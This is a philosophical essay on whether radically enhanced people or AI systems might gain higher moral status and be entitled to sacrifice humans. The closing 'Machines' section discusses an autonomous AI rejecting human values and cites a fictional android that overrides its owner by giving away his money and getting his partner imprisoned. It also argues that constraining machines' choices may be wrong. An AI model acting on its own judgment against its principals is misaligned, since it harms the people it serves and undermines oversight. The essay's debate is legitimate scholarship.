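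Wasserman questions whether it would be wrong to create post-persons merely because meeting their needs would be such a burden. He compares Agar to a reluctant parent who "accentuates the negative" and plans for the worst case. Children are needy too, and nobody has to have them, but we don't normally think it wrong to do so. The comparison helps only up to a point, because most of the burden of raising children falls on parents, who usually chose to have them. Post-persons might burden people who had no say in their creation, for example by making those people eligible for medical experiments.

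Wasserman's remark about the worst case seems right, though. Douglas discusses a strong version of the precautionary principle, which forbids any policy that carries a serious risk, whatever its benefits. He objects that the alternatives may be just as risky, in which case the principle would forbid every option and be useless. Without enhancement, for example, we might fail to solve global problems such as climate change in time. Agar's argument is less extreme, and he could accept moderate enhancements that don't threaten to raise anyone's moral status. But to settle the matter, he would have to consider how badly things might go without post-persons as well as with them.

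### Permissible harm

*Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?* raises a more fundamental objection to Agar's earlier book, *Humanity's End*. The objection is that unenhanced humans have a reason to prevent enhanced people from existing because of the harm they might cause only if that harm would be morally impermissible. If the enhanced people are also morally enhanced, they are unlikely to cause such harm. This objection would defeat Agar's later argument, because he assumes that post-persons would harm us only when they were entitled to.

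The principle seems too strong, because people can have good reason to avoid a situation in which others may permissibly harm them. Even if it is right to sacrifice the reactor workers in an emergency, we had a very good reason to prevent it. Agar makes much the same point about fair rationing after climate change.

We seem to have no reason to avoid some permissible harms. Douglas imagines a student, Jane, who can't afford the latest textbook but has access to cognitive-enhancing drugs that her classmates aren't using. Taking the drugs makes her classmates less competitive, but they already had an unfair advantage, so she may have no reason to hold back. Our present immunity, by contrast, doesn't give us an unfair advantage over post-persons, because none exist.

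The reactor comparison gives Agar only limited support. A failing reactor threatens people who were safe before, so it would plainly have been better to avoid the emergency. A supreme opportunity, by contrast, arises because somebody could be much better off. If the benefits to post-persons count in favour of creating them, as Douglas thinks, creating the opportunity might be justified even though creating the emergency would not be. The permissible-harm objection therefore doesn't defeat Agar by itself, and we still have to ask whether those benefits can outweigh our losses.

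Agar replied to his commentators in *Still afraid of needy post-persons* (2013), whose title suggests that they had not reassured him. Later that year he published *We must not create beings with moral status superior to our own*. He also devoted a chapter of *Truly Human Enhancement* to the subject, including a section on what complaint mere persons can make about the harms they suffer in mixed societies.

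Rakić, whose title reverses that of Agar's second piece, argues that we have a duty to create post-persons so long as they are morally enhanced, meaning that they would always act as they believe they should. He expects such beings to be more reluctant to wipe us out than we are to wipe out chimpanzees or dogs, and perhaps to feel indebted to us for creating them. But he agrees with Agar that they might sacrifice some of us in supreme emergencies or for supreme opportunities. He also argues that a decision by them to annihilate us would necessarily be morally superior to our wish to survive, because they would be better judges of what is right.

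Even if Rakić is right about post-persons' judgment, it doesn't follow that we should create them. Agar already assumes that if post-persons sacrificed us, they would be right to do so. Rakić adds that we have a duty to improve our own moral judgments, but this doesn't by itself establish a duty to create other beings whose judgments are better than ours.

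## What the arguments imply for beings more capable than humans

Hauskeller doubts that enhanced people would have a higher moral status than ours. This bears on what we would owe beings far more capable than we are, and on whether they would be entitled to sacrifice us. He introduces Agar's view as the claim that post-persons would be "morally justified" in sacrificing us. But most people who kill have the same moral status as their victims. If radically enhanced people turned out to be our equals, they could still kill us, though it would be wrong. Hauskeller's doubt about status doesn't reduce this danger, which Agar sets aside by assuming an orderly transition.

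Equal moral status might not secure our place in society. Buchanan doubts that anyone could rank above persons, yet he worries about what enhanced people might do. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray, 2020) recounts Buchanan's comparison with card games. Bridge players may leave out people who can only play Go Fish, a simple children's game, because they can't contribute to the game. Enhanced people might exclude us from economic and political life for the same reason, or make decisions for us to protect us, and whether that would be fair depends on more than our moral status.

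### Whether enhanced people would rank below us or above us

Gray proposes that the more susceptible a being is to harm, the higher its moral status. He thinks radical enhancement would therefore lower people's status, because it would give them direct control over their own minds. Surgeons already treat Parkinson's disease and some cases of depression with electrodes in the brain, and researchers have changed how mice feed and hunt by stimulating particular neurons with light. Gray imagines people with optical fibres throughout their brains who could choose a mood on a smartwatch and turn down their pain, which would make them much less vulnerable than we are.

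Gray tests this on a case in which someone needs an organ and two hospitals have willing donors. One hospital uses anaesthetics and the other doesn't believe in them. We should obviously take the organ from the first, where the donor will suffer less. Post-persons could block the pain themselves, so Gray concludes that we should prefer them as donors too. Similarly, on a sinking ship they should be last into the lifeboats, because they wouldn't feel the cold water or the fear of drowning.

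The hospital case shows that pain matters when we choose a donor, but patients don't lose moral status under anaesthetic. Gray mentions Jo Cameron, a 71-year-old woman who feels little anxiety and described childbirth as a tickle. She might be a good person to ask for a kidney, but it would be outrageous to put her last in line for a lifeboat. Gray could reply that status changes only when someone is less vulnerable in many ways at once.

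The sinking ship raises a more serious problem, because death by drowning may be a greater harm to someone who has a richer life ahead. Gray allows that post-persons might have a more valuable inner life than ours. Gray also considers whether animals might outrank us because they are more vulnerable, and tentatively answers that their inner lives are probably much less rich, so they can't feel our deepest kinds of sadness and loss. If a poorer inner life makes animals less vulnerable to harm, a richer one should make post-persons more vulnerable. Gray adds that post-persons will have packed more living into the same number of years, but this concerns fairness and has little to do with vulnerability.

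Hauskeller's commentary appeared seven years before Gray's article, so we can only infer what he would say about it. He would probably agree with its starting point, since Gray suggests that we might lack moral concern for invulnerable gods for much the same reason that Hauskeller denies rocks any moral status. Gray's conclusion is also compatible with Hauskeller's, which is only that we lack grounds for expecting enhanced people to have a *higher* status. To go further and say that they would be our equals, Hauskeller would have to reject Gray's premise that being less open to pain and distress lowers a person's status overall. The shorthand view lets him do so, because we would have less reason to worry about hurting people who can switch off pain, but as much reason as ever not to kill them or overrule their decisions.

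Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, argues that the respect-based account, which Buchanan used to explain why all persons are equal, requires us to rank post-persons above ourselves. Terrill grants Buchanan that nothing ranks above full moral status, but defines post-persons as having a higher status than ours and assumes that they exist in some possible world. In such a world, therefore, only post-persons have full status and ours is partial. Terrill, borrowing a phrase from Sarah Chan, concludes that our present belief that we have full status would then be "something of a moral fiction".

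The conclusion depends mostly on the definition. Terrill anticipates this complaint and answers that the respect-based account is committed on principle to honouring greater capacities, and that ignoring them would be like treating a brilliant mathematician as if she didn't know basic arithmetic. But we can acknowledge the mathematician's ability without giving her a stronger right not to be killed. Terrill also has to call our own capacities "rudimentary" compared with those of post-persons, and a Kantian can again reply that our capacity for practical reason would be no smaller than before.

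Hauskeller could accept that post-persons would, by definition, rank above us. But he would have to reject, again by inference, the premise that radically enhanced people would be post-persons. Terrill doesn't argue against the view that moral status is merely shorthand for other moral concepts, and expressly leaves that question aside.

Terrill thinks that anyone who accepts the respect-based account should regard post-persons' greater immunity from sacrifice as justified. Out of self-interest, we might still worry about how a lower status would affect our safety. Terrill suggests that we strengthen the protections for beings with partial status now, which would help animals immediately and us later. One model is Mary Anne Warren's principle against cruelty, which forbids killing sentient beings or making them suffer unless there is no other feasible way to further the goals of beings with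 a stronger status. That exception would allow the lethal medical experiments that Agar fears if post-persons had no feasible alternative.

Terrill also quotes Hauskeller on situations in which "we cannot protect all, and have to sacrifice some". Such situations arise among equals too, as when a hospital has two dying patients and one ventilator. Even if an enhanced person had no higher moral status than ours, she could sometimes have the better claim to be saved, perhaps because she was more likely to survive.

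### Whether enhanced people would harm us

In *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, Crutchfield argues that even if post-persons were entitled to sacrifice us, this would count against creating them only if we could expect them to do it. Crutchfield's post-persons have moral capacities so much greater than ours that they have a higher moral status. Crutchfield predicts their behavior using the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's account of moral exemplars, people whom we still admire after careful reflection. One such exemplar is Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer inspector who risked his life to bring food and medicine to Jews hiding from the Nazis in the sewers of Lvov. Exemplars like Socha put other people's interests before their own. Crutchfield reasons that moral post-persons would be at least as good, so they would put our interests first, and that they would be better than us at preventing catastrophes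 such as runaway climate change. Crutchfield therefore concludes that we should create them for our own sake.

Agar's fear that post-persons might sacrifice us doesn't depend on their being selfish. A researcher who experiments on monkeys may be acting entirely for her patients' sake. A post-person might likewise give up everything for others and still sacrifice one of us to cure a thousand other post-persons. If Agar is right that post-persons would have a higher moral status than we do, it might even think it ought to make that sacrifice.

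Crutchfield considers a related objection, that Socha might not have taken the same risks for chimpanzees, and replies that concern widens as moral status rises. People care about more kinds of animals than chimpanzees do, and post-persons would care about more still. But people also farm animals and experiment on them, which chimpanzees don't, so greater capacities seem to have brought both more concern for other species and more use of them.

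It is also unclear whether any enhancement would produce the people Crutchfield describes. By Crutchfield's definition, moral post-persons put others first, so the prediction that they would do so can't be wrong, but it doesn't tell us what a real enhancement would do. We may also be wrong about who the exemplars are. Zagzebski's other example is Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities, where volunteers live with people who have mental disabilities. In 2020 an inquiry that L'Arche had commissioned found that Vanier had sexually abused several women. Crutchfield's general answer is that if we are mistaken about exemplars, we need moral post-persons even more, to correct us. But if we can be that wrong about exemplars, we can't rely on them to predict how post-persons would behave.

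Gray also expects enhanced people to treat us well, since they could dampen their own irritation and aggression, but concedes that nothing guarantees it. Gray points out that we don't demand such a guarantee from schools and are satisfied if education makes people better on average. That standard is reasonable for schools, but one post-person who turned out badly could usually do far more damage than one such pupil.

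Crutchfield assumes that morally better beings would be good for us, which is probably the premise Hauskeller would have to reject. He comes close to rejecting it in *What Is it Like to be a Bot?*, his chapter in a 2021 collection on science fiction edited by Dainton and colleagues. He discusses Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me*, in which a man called Charlie buys an android, Adam, with a built-in desire to do what is right. Adam gives away all of Charlie's money because other people need it more, and gets Charlie's girlfriend sent to prison for framing a rapist. Hauskeller concludes that thinking machines may turn out to be "too good, or good in the wrong way". Moral post-persons might be like Adam, and Crutchfield even allows that they might intervene when we were mistaken about our own interests.

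Crutchfield and Hauskeller also differ about freedom. Crutchfield thinks it would be better if moral post-persons could not refuse to save us than if they were free and let us die. Hauskeller has argued against forcing moral enhancement on people, even to avert disaster, because we value their freedom as well as their goodness.

### Machines

Hauskeller's commentary is about enhanced humans, whereas Sparrow's opens with futurists who expect our cybernetic creations to surpass us soon. An enhanced human was a person before the enhancement, so nobody doubts that she has moral status. Anyone who thinks that a machine could have a higher moral status than ours must first show that it has moral status at all.

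In *Automatic Sweethearts for Transhumanists*, a chapter about robot lovers, Hauskeller (2017) distinguishes real persons, who are self-aware and self-concerned, from "pseudo-persons", which only behave as if they were. If robots became real persons, we would have to ask what their moral status was and whether they were free to turn us down. The website Sentientism describes his moral outlook as "sentiocentric", which means roughly that beings matter if they can feel. On that view, a machine that felt nothing would matter no more than a rock, however capable or dangerous it was.

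In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes three ways in which future beings, including AI systems, might matter more than humans. (He uses "standing" for what Buchanan calls status.) They might have much more of something that already matters, such as happiness or rationality. Schwitzgebel recognizes that something like Buchanan's threshold may prevent this from raising their standing, since we don't give extra weight to people who feel stronger joys and sorrows. An AI system might still take priority over us if the difference were great enough to become a difference in kind. Or its interests might weigh more in practice even though it was formally our equal, just as utilitarians put humans before mice because humans have richer experiences.

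Future beings might also have some capacity we can't conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Schwitzgebel points out that if several capacities matter morally, we have no clear reason to think humans have all of them. Hauskeller could accept this possibility and still see no reason to expect it.

His doubt is less help against Schwitzgebel's remaining suggestion, which is about how to count persons. An AI person might split into a hundred copies and later merge them. We could count it as one person, a hundred or something in between, and Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no determinate answer. If each copy counted as a person, the hundred together could outweigh one of us in the kind of emergency McMahan describes, even though no copy ranked above a human.

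Hauskeller's chapter on bots, written in 2019, is mostly about what thinking machines would do. He was pessimistic about machine consciousness but saw no grounds for ruling it out. He denied that existing machines were really intelligent, since AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, would never decide that Go was boring and try something else. The example was soon out of date, because by the time the collection appeared, its editors were describing GPT-3, a language model that could write philosophy, poetry and computer programs. But Hauskeller's main argument concerns a machine that chooses its own aims, and it doesn't depend on what machines could do in 2019.

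Hauskeller argues that a truly intelligent machine could think for itself and therefore question any values we gave it. Our values come from living with a human body and human emotions. A machine's existence would be so different that we have no reason to expect it to reach similar values. One of the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for developing AI safely, calls for highly autonomous systems whose goals can be "assured to align with human values". Hauskeller replies that this "demands the impossible", because a really autonomous system might always come to reject our values.

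This is a convincing argument that we have no guarantee machines will share our values. But we can't be certain how our children will turn out either, and most of them come to share many of our values. Hauskeller has to rely on machines' different way of life to show that they are *likely* to differ from us, and that is less conclusive. He admits that we can easily imagine a machine taking its moral outlook from humanity's collective wisdom. He worries that such a machine, like Adam, might apply our principles more strictly than we do and have no patience with our compromises.

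Hauskeller also thinks it is ethically problematic to make a machine incapable of making choices we dislike. We probably wouldn't do this to our children even if we could, and he asks why we have no such qualms about AI. If machines had moral standing, our obligations to them might limit what we could do to protect ourselves from them.

Hauskeller's alarm about intelligent machines is consistent with his earlier view that creating post-persons would not be wrong, because the alarm is not about moral status. Enhanced humans would give him less cause for alarm, since they would start out with human bodies and upbringings. But if values depend on what it is like to be a certain kind of creature, a telepath who had lived for thousands of years might end up with values almost as foreign to us as a machine's.
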